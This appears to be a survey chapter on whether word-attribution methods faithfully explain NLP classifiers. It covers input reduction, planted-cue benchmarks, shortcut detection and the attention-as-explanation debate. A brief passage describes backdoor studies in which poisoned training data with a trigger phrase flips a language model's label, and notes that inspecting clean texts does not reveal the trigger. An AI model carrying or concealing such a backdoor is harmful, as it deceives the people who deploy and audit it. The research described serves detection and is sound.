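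They also compared the trained networks and found that those whose scores matched the rationales better did not classify unfamiliar reviews better. They tested only one pre-trained model and one task, sentiment classification. Sentiment may be a hard case for the method, since a review's verdict can depend on a "but" or a "not" that an annotator has no reason to highlight.

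## Questions cut down to a few meaningless words with the prediction unchanged

Ghaeini and colleagues deleted the words that should have justified an answer, and many answers stayed the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead deleted the words that attribution scores rated as unimportant. Often only a fragment such as "did" or "dancing" remained, and the model still gave its original answer. If the scores were a good guide to the model's reasons, the remaining words should have been those reasons.

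A model can therefore still make the correct prediction from words that give a person no reason for it. It is less clear how much this reveals about how the model handles the full text.

### How input reduction works

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction. It starts from the model's prediction *y* for a text *x*. The importance of a word is the fall in the probability of *y*, which they call the model's confidence, when that word alone is missing:

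$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here *f* is a probability rather than a logit, and *x*₋ᵢ is the text without word *i*. The program deletes the word with the lowest importance, rescores the remaining words, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. Calculating importance exactly requires a separate run of the model for every word, so Feng and colleagues approximated it with gradient times input. They report that this selects the same words for deletion.

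Always deleting the lowest-ranked word may not produce the shortest fragment. The method therefore also uses beam search, which explores several orders of deletion at once. At each step, it can remove any of the five lowest-ranked words, or choose from fewer once the text is short.

They tested this on three tasks, using recurrent networks of the kind common before BERT. In SQuAD, the model marks the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it classifies whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The program shortened only the question or the hypothesis, and it never used the gold label. Because it stopped before the prediction changed, the model's accuracy on the fragments necessarily equals its accuracy on the full texts.

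In one SQuAD paragraph, two football teams practised in different places, the Panthers at the San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The SQuAD model picks the first and last word of its answer separately, so there are two confidence scores at each step of shortening the question.

| Question | Confidence (first word, last word) | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
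| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The model predicts "Stanford University" every time. The team's name is the only word a reader could use to determine which of the two places is correct, yet it has the lowest score and is removed first. After that, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays near 0.9 until "Where" is removed.

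The attribution scores worked as intended here. A map of the full question would have left "Broncos" unhighlighted, which a careful reader could have taken as a warning. Feng and colleagues therefore locate the fault in the model rather than in the attribution method.

### What remained, and what people made of it

The mean lengths below come from the manuscript version of Feng and colleagues' paper. For the human figures, they took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave one group of crowd workers the full texts and another group the fragments.

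| Task | Mean words before | Mean words after | Model's confidence on fragments | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.5 | 2.3 | slightly lower | 80.6 (F1) | 31.7 (F1) |
| SNLI, entailment | 7.5 (all classes) | 1.5 (all classes) | slightly lower (all classes) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
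| VQA | 6.2 | 2.3 | higher | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The paper plots confidence as curves and gives no averages, so exact values are available only for individual examples. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrinks to "did", and confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.78 to 0.91. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "dancing". The model still predicts "contradiction", although "dancing" is consistent with the premise, but its confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706. For a question about the colour of a flower, one figure in the paper shows confidence rising and another shows it falling.

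People did much worse on the fragments in SQuAD, VQA and the entailment class. But they still got 60.6% of contradictions right, well above the one in three expected from guessing. Some of those fragments contain enough to justify the answer. For example, one premise describes a man adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping", which is enough for a person to answer "contradiction". Accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, perhaps because "neutral" is the natural answer when a fragment contains very little information.

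In another test, workers saw the full text with two fragments of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose the better one. They preferred the input-reduction fragment between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task and class. Feng and colleagues describe this as almost fifty-fifty, which is fair for most of the results but less so for the 61.6% on VQA.

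### How the top-ranked word can be the next to go

Another SQuAD question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The program first deletes "contest". In the shortened question, "advertisement" has the highest score and "QuickBooks" the lowest, so the program deletes "QuickBooks". "Advertisement" then has the lowest score, and the program deletes it next. It continues until only "What" remains.

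Some invented confidences show how this can happen without any error in the calculation.

| Missing from the question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 |
| "QuickBooks" | 0.90 |
| "advertisement" | 0.50 |
| both | 0.91 |

At the start, "advertisement" scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and "QuickBooks" scores 0. Once "QuickBooks" is removed, "advertisement" scores 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01. Both scores for "advertisement" are correct, but they come from different pairs of texts. The first shows that the model's confidence depends on "advertisement" when "QuickBooks" is present. It does not show that "advertisement" is necessary for the prediction, because the model is just as confident when both words are missing.

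Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. For a small change δ in the embeddings,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H(x)\,\delta$$

where ∇*f* holds the first derivatives and *H* the second. A change can have almost no effect on the output, because ∇*f* · δ is close to zero, and still shift the derivatives a great deal, because *H*δ is large. The scores of all the other words then change too. This cannot happen with the logit of a linear classifier, where *H* is zero. Removing a whole word from a real network is not a small change, so these formulas only sketch the mechanism.

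An attribution map therefore applies only to the exact text it was computed for. Deleting a word marked as irrelevant can make even a faithful map out of date.

### Overconfidence, and training against it

Second-order sensitivity explains why the highlighted words change, but not why the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues attribute the unchanged prediction to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability on ordinary texts, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about nonsense. To check whether too much training was the cause, they ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the data. The earlier versions gave similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) still find overconfidence in current instruction-tuned models.

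The training data probably contributed as well. Feng and colleagues fed 150 SNLI fragments to a second model with a different design, and it gave the same answer as the first for 81.3% of them. That much agreement would be surprising if the fragments only exploited quirks of one network. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that annotators often used certain words, such as "sleeping", when they wrote hypotheses to contradict a premise. A model can learn to associate "sleeping" with "contradiction" whatever the premise is. Feng and colleagues mention such patterns but mainly blame poor uncertainty estimates. The two explanations are compatible, since a pattern in the data could determine which answer a fragment gets, and poor uncertainty estimates could explain the model's high confidence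 in that answer.

To reduce the problem, they generated fragments from the whole training set and trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}\mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on full texts. The second rewards high entropy on the fragments *x̃*. Entropy, ℍ = −Σ *p* log *p*, is highest when all answers are equally probable. The weight λ balances the two sums.

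| Task | Model's accuracy on full texts | Mean words left | People's accuracy on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 (F1) |
| SNLI, entailment | 85.71 → 85.72 (all classes) | 1.50 → 2.20 (all classes) | 27.7 → 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.7 → 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.6 → 63.9 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The question about Tesla now shrinks only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People may do better because the new fragments are longer, so a fairer test is how often they prefer these fragments to random ones of the same length. That rate rose from 53.7% to 62.8% on SQuAD and by 7 to 8 points in each SNLI class, but barely changed on VQA. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the fragments, so the gain depended on using the fragments that input reduction had found.

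The improvement is limited. SNLI hypotheses still shrink to about two words, and the model still labels "two man dancing" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.717. The SQuAD fragments more than doubled in length while accuracy on full texts stayed almost the same, so a model's behaviour on fragments can change a lot without much effect on its ordinary performance.

### Whether a fragment reveals how the model treats the full text

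Elazar and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from a model's output on part of its input. If the prediction stays the same, the output alone doesn't show whether the model was relying on that part all along or is behaving unpredictably on a kind of text absent from its training.

Instead of deleting text, they keep the hypothesis, replace the premise with one from another example, and check whether the model changes its answer to "neutral", as it should for two unrelated sentences. Both sentences are still ordinary text. Across ten datasets, they found that how much a model relied on one half of the input depended mainly on the dataset.

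Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used hand-written edits to test whether models ignore context. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on only part of each SNLI example. It reached 70% accuracy, against 91% for a copy trained on the full examples. They then chose examples that simpler models had got right, either from partial input or from word patterns alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, and the hypothesis about riding an ox in a desert stayed the same. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. The full-input model was right on 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, but on only 42% of those that went from "neutral" to "entailment".

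This reply is strongest against the last steps of a reduction. When only "did" is left of the question, the SQuAD model may be choosing whatever span in the paragraph looks most like an answer, much as the attack classifier falls back on its constant when given a weather report. It may not answer the full question that way. The reply is weaker against the Broncos example, because "Broncos" had the lowest score while the question was still intact. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" could settle this. If the model still answered "Stanford University", the team's name would not be affecting its answer. Feng and colleagues do not report such a test.

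### Shortened prompts for large language models

The closest recent counterpart with large language models is *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025), which uses attribution scores to shorten prompts and save money. It deletes all the low-scoring tokens at once and measures accuracy, without requiring the prediction to stay the same. For comparison, it also tests keeping random tokens or the least salient ones instead. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at classifying sentiment when it received half of the tokens. With the full text, its accuracy was about 0.96. GlobEnc is an attribution method based on attention weights and the size of the vectors they act on, and DecompX is the method that Ferreira and colleagues used.

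| Half of the tokens kept | Scores from GlobEnc | Scores from DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| most salient | 0.932 | 0.641 |
| random | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| least salient | 0.626 | 0.696 |

When DecompX ranked the words by salience, o3-mini did better on the least salient half than on the most salient half, and much better on a random half than on either. The scores came from a separate BERT model, so they do not measure what influenced o3-mini. The good result on random halves also differs from Feng and colleagues' finding, because half the words of an opinionated text are usually enough for a person to classify it.

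Removing tokens reduced accuracy far more on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 0.961 to about 0.38 when o3-mini received a random 80% of the tokens, and to about 0.04 when it received the least salient 80%. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the sentiment and question-answering tests during training, but concede that leftover cues or general knowledge could explain the results equally well.

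Even recent models soon lose accuracy when the deletions follow a fixed rule. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions with words removed by part of speech. Accuracy fell as they removed more classes of words and collapsed at the strictest level, which kept at most 15 nouns and numbers. That level also limited answers to 20 tokens, so truncated answers may account for part of the collapse.

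Input reduction instead searches each text for words it can delete without changing the prediction. Its results show that fragments that preserve the prediction are easy to find for the networks of 2018, but deleting different words from the same text may still change the prediction.

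## Sentiment and toxicity classifiers with a planted cue

When Feng and colleagues deleted "Broncos", the prediction stayed the same, but they didn't know which words the model had used instead. With almost any ordinary text, we don't know which words a model used. When four attribution methods disagree about "eastwood" in a movie review, we can't tell which are right, because we don't know whether BERT relied on the name.

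Bastings and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) added nonsense tokens to the training data that determined the label, checked that the classifier had learned to use them, and measured how often each attribution method ranked them at the top. Sarpong and Commey point out that this shows, under controlled conditions, what the model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot do.

For BERT, one of the simplest attribution methods almost always ranked the planted tokens highest, while several better-known methods often missed them. But the planted tokens scored about as high when they made the classifier contradict the review as when its prediction matched the review.

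### Planting the cue and checking that it worked

The planted cues imitate shortcuts that real classifiers learn. Toxicity classifiers tend to treat words for social groups as signs of toxicity. A sentiment classifier can label a movie review positive because it contains "7 out of 10", even if the rest of the review is negative. The number 7 means little without the words around it, so Bastings and colleagues tested cues of two tokens as well as one.

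| Cue | What sets the label | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| single token | "#0" gives label 0 and "#1" gives label 1 | 1 |
| token in context | the same, but only if another special token is also in the text | 2 |
| ordered pair | both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the first sets the label | 2 |

Bastings and colleagues' summary of the work gives an ordered-pair example with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative), but with only "zeroa" it keeps its original label of 1 (positive).

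The researchers used three English datasets: SST2, which has movie-review sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, which has full reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. To plant each cue, they copied random texts, inserted the cue's tokens at random positions, and set the label by the cue's rule. They added enough of these copies to make the dataset 20% larger. For two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone was enough to determine it. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network, on each mixture of original and altered texts.

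In the first check, every test text contained the cue, and accuracy was at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM across the nine combinations of dataset and cue. In the second, models trained without the cue scored 50% on the same test sets, so the rest of the text did not help predict the labels. The cue contradicts the original label in about half of these texts, where it has to outweigh everything else. Other words may still influence the output, but it is reasonable to expect the planted tokens to rank above them.

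Neither check fully covers the token-in-context cue. Every text in that cue's test set contains both tokens, so a classifier that ignored the context token and used only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. This is unlikely, because such a classifier would often have misclassified the training texts that contain only one of the tokens.

Planting the cues lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points for any dataset. A developer who looked only at the usual test results would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier had also learned a meaningless rule.

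### Two ways to score a ranking

Let *C(x)* be the *k* planted tokens in text *x*, and top_*r*(*x*) the *r* tokens that a method ranks highest. Over a test set *D*,

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap C(x)|}{k},\qquad \text{mean rank}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r: C(x)\subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}$$

Precision at *k* is the share of planted tokens among the top *k*, and mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find them all. Suppose a method ranks the words of the "charming" sentence in the order "zeroa", "charming", "onea", "fun". One of the top two is planted, so precision is 0.5, and the second planted token is in third place, so the rank is 3. If the method puts both planted tokens first in a second sentence, its precision there is 1 and its rank is 2. Across the two sentences, average precision is 0.75 and mean rank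 is 2.5. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

A precision near 0.5 on a pair often means that the method finds one token but ranks the other far down, and the mean rank shows how far. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm of the gradient has a precision of 0.56 but a mean rank of 13, and the averaged gradient has a precision of 0.60 but a mean rank of 21.

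### Which methods found the cue

The table shows the range of precision at *k* across the datasets. Integrated gradients is applied here to the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text, in which an "unknown word" token replaces the deleted words.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
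| averaged gradient | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
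| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The L2 norm is clearly best for BERT. Its lowest precision is 0.87, for the token-in-context cue in the long IMDB reviews, and its mean rank, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the best possible in all nine cases. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a BERT classifier that reads a single text has learned a simple word pattern.

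That advice doesn't apply to the LSTM, where the L2 norm usually finds only one token of a pair, while gradient times input finds every cue that is a single token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. A method that succeeds on a simple cue can also do much worse on a harder one. In the LSTM, gradient times input scores 1.00 on single tokens in IMDB but 0.35 on tokens in context.

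Settings that a user might never notice also matter. When integrated gradients with the mask baseline explains the probability instead of the logit, its precision on single tokens in Wikipedia comments drops from 0.69 to 0.27. LIME's precision on the same texts drops from 1.00 to 0.67 when it uses 100 perturbed copies of each text instead of 3,000. With BERT and a zero baseline, integrated gradients does no better than gradient times input, and taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes no difference. Completeness doesn't help, because it fixes only the sum of the scores, not which word scores highest.

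The averaged gradient is among the weakest methods for both networks. This is relevant to the event detector of Ghaeini and colleagues, who summed each word's derivatives. Summing ranks words in the same order as averaging, because the average is the sum divided by the embedding length, which is the same for every word. Their detector was a convolutional network, so its scores may have been better than these, but positive and negative derivatives cancel in any network. For example, a word with derivatives of 3 and −3 gets a summed score of 0 but an L2 score of 4.24.

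### When the decisive word counts as evidence against the answer

The low scores for BERT are partly due to attributions with the wrong sign. For single tokens in IMDB, the averaged gradient of the logit has a precision of 0.41 and a mean rank of 132, so the cue ranks first in 41% of the reviews. Its average rank in the other 59% must be about 223, which is near the bottom, since these reviews have roughly 200 tokens. The cue probably had a large attribution score in most reviews, but the score was often negative. The same calculation for gradient times input also puts the cue near the bottom when it isn't at the top.

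Bastings and colleagues rank words by how much they support the prediction, so a word with a strongly negative score comes last. This favours the L2 norm, which is never negative. When the planted token has a strongly negative score, a coloured map would mark it brightly as evidence against the prediction it caused. That is a serious error, but a different one from giving the token no colour. Ranking by absolute value might have improved the results of some of the weaker methods, though the paper doesn't report such a test.

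With two-token cues, a negative score may be defensible. When "zeroa" comes before "onea", class 0 wins, but "onea" may still push the classifier towards class 1. Like "good" in "not good", it then has no single contribution that is obviously correct. A single-token cue, however, is the whole reason for the answer, so giving it a negative score is misleading.

Other tests with a known answer don't always favour the same method. *GECOBench* (2024) controls the gendered words in its sentences and checks whether attribution methods find the ones that distinguish the classes. Integrated gradients did best for all its BERT models, and LIME was also among the best. The benchmark bases its correct answers on which words distinguish the classes in the data, whereas Bastings and colleagues also checked that their classifiers had learned the planted rule. People also preferred integrated gradients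 in an experiment described later, but the planted-cue tests give little reason to choose it for BERT.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a difference between adding evidence and removing it. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They scored features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, instead of words. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, had split the model's internal state into thousands of these features, each meant to respond to something recognisable.

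They then tested whether Shapley values ranked the features that the edit had changed above randomly chosen others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for deleted words, even though the deletions moved the model's output in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out. If word scores behave similarly, they would be least useful for predictions that depend on something missing from the text, such as the answer "no event".

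### Correct answers for a bad reason

BERT is almost always right on the cue-only tests, but for a reason no reader would accept. If it classifies "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" as negative, the answer is correct only because the planted rule set the gold label.

Bastings and colleagues also built test sets in which the cue always flipped the original label, and got very similar results. Readers therefore can't tell from a highlighted cue whether the classifier's answer agrees with the review or contradicts it. Like the header words in the newsgroup posts, the cue is still a reason to doubt the classifier on new texts. Readers would not see that reason if the attribution method missed the cue and ranked "charming" or "dull" first.

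Unlike nonsense tokens, actors' names occur in real reviews. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and tested it on reviews in which they had replaced the original actor's name with one of these two. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over four training runs.

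| Test reviews | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The name planted in negative training reviews makes GPT-2 more accurate on negative reviews and much less accurate on positive ones. It pushes the prediction toward negative in both cases, so highlighting the name cannot show which predictions are correct. A developer who looked only at negative reviews might conclude that the name was useful evidence. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained the name associated with the opposite label.

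Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. These heads respond to the name and push the output towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. Disabling them raised accuracy on positive reviews with the misleading name by 18.5 points to 81.4%. It also lowered accuracy on negative reviews with the same name by 13.9 points to 74.8%, because the shortcut had been producing some of the correct answers there.

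They also compared attribution methods by how well the absolute values of the scores separated the planted name from a random one. LIME and their own method, which adds up what the influential heads take from each word, did better than integrated gradients. The gap between the two names' scores varied less with their method than with LIME, and their method needs only one run of the model, compared with LIME's 3,000. So far, this test has covered only names in movie reviews, and they warn that their method may highlight a full stop merely because the model has collected information there from the rest of the sentence.

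### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which tokens were planted and how many each text contained, so they could score a method by whether it found them. "Zeroa" at the top of a map would also look odd to almost anyone, while an actor's name or "7 out of 10" would be easier to dismiss as part of the review. A developer might also never open a text that contains the cue.

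The work of Bastings and colleagues has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. It tests only word cues in binary classification of English text, and each result comes from a single training run. It doesn't cover more abstract cues, such as how many words two sentences share, which don't correspond to any particular highlight. The published results also don't show how high the planted tokens would rank in a model that had learned to ignore them, so they don't measure false alarms.

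Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both problems, but on images. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They classed a model as relying on the cue if adding it switched more than 85% of other predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

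The tag test compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88, while maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81. For simple gradients on the dog photographs, the normal model's maps scored higher (0.76) than those from the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model was using it. The blurred background was harder to detect with any method.

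Adebayo and colleagues imitated a developer who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the two models on images without it. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42, so relying on the tag had changed the maps of ordinary images too. But a developer normally has only one of the two models, and its map of an ordinary image gives no sign of the missing tag.

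They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient maps, whether or not people had been warned about possible cues. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and had seen, instead of gradient maps, explanations that test the model for concepts someone names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them.

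Unknown cues may also be deliberate. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies poisoned training data in which a trigger phrase or token changes the label. It uses seven-billion-parameter language models on tasks that include SST2 and toxicity. A developer who inspects only clean texts would never see the trigger, whatever the attribution method.

One alternative is to search the training data for cues first and then test whether the classifier uses them. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps the patterns that statistical tests link to a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated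 label falls, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a dataset of premise and hypothesis pairs like SNLI. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa used six, despite having the same training data. For sentiment classifiers, the search found patterns associated with the labels, but none that the classifiers used. Finding a cue in the data therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it. The approach still depends on a language model to propose the right pattern and to judge whether a rewritten text means the same as the original, and it can miss a cue that no short program can describe.

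## Attention weights replaced while the prediction stays the same

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had no planted cue to check highlights against, so they changed the highlights and watched the prediction. For one negative film review, the highlight fell on "waste" and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. When they moved the highlight to "was", the probability was still 0.01.

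The highlights in this case were attention weights, numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that one cannot change these weights separately from the network that learned to produce them. But their own experiments produced accurate networks with very different highlights.

### What an attention weight measures

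Most of the networks in this dispute are BiLSTMs, LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state, a list of numbers, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state *h_t* a score *e_t*, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and passes the weighted average to the output layer. Leaving out the constant, the logit is

$$z=\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k)}$$

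Attention gives each word one weight, and the weights require no extra computation, so researchers began to display them as heat maps. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the natural assumption that a word with a high weight, such as 0.9, was responsible for the answer.

But the weight applies to a hidden state, and in a BiLSTM the state at "was" can contain information from "waste". The invented numbers below show why this matters. The second and third columns give the logit the network would produce if all the weight were on that one word.

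| Word | Logit, states mix information | Logit, states do not mix | Original weight | Replaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | −4.2 | +0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "was" | −4.6 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "waste" | −4.9 | −5.4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Moving the weight from "waste" to "was" changes the probability of "positive" only from 0.008 to 0.010 if the states mix information, but raises it from 0.008 to 0.43 if they don't. The two heat maps look the same in both networks, but the output depends much more on which word has the weight when the states don't mix information.

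### Searching for a different heat map

Jain and Wallace trained networks on eight classification datasets and two sets of question-answering tasks. They first compared the attention weights with two other word scores. One was an unsigned version of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when a single word is removed.

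The table gives agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scores rank the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two scores agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. Each cell shows the average τ for texts that the network assigned to class 0, then the average for texts it assigned to class 1. The "separate words" network processes each word independently of its neighbours.

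| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
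| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |

The agreement is much higher when the states don't mix information, as the invented example suggests. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise, and that the scores might still agree on the few most important words. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average.

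Low agreement doesn't show which score is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither comparison score is the ground truth, and gradient times input was unreliable on some networks in the planted-cue tests. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), Neely and colleagues later argued that agreement between methods should not count as a test when the correct answer is unknown.

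The other experiments don't need a comparison score. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing its hidden states. For the "waste" review, the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no highlighted word in common.

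In every dataset, the search found many texts with alternative weights close to that maximum. In the examples Jain and Wallace print, the new weights changed the output by 0.005 for an SST sentence, 0.004 for an IMDB review and 0.001 for a newsgroup post.

The diabetes notes were an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, moving the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in such notes are strong evidence and nothing else replaces them. The limit of 0.01 is also looser than it seems for confident predictions. If the original probability is 0.01, any new probability up to 0.02 passes, so the logit can take any value below about −3.9.

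### Training a network to produce the other heat map

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlations convincing but reject the search for alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights after training, one text at a time. No single network therefore had to produce the alternative weights for every text. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output.

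They also tested whether the networks needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word in a text the same weight. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. They dropped both datasets because changing weights that a network doesn't need reveals little about attention in networks that rely on it.

To see how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly changed on SST. On diabetes notes without a diagnosis, they varied widely from this alone, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

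Wiegreffe and Pinter's replacement for the search was to train a whole new network *a* that imitates the outputs *ŷ* of the original network *b* while moving its attention weights away:

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

With two classes, TVD is the difference between the two probabilities. KL measures how far one set of weights is from the other, and a larger λ rewards larger differences. In the table, the most accurate imitators have an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4.

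| Dataset | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, imitator | Mean change in probability | Mean divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
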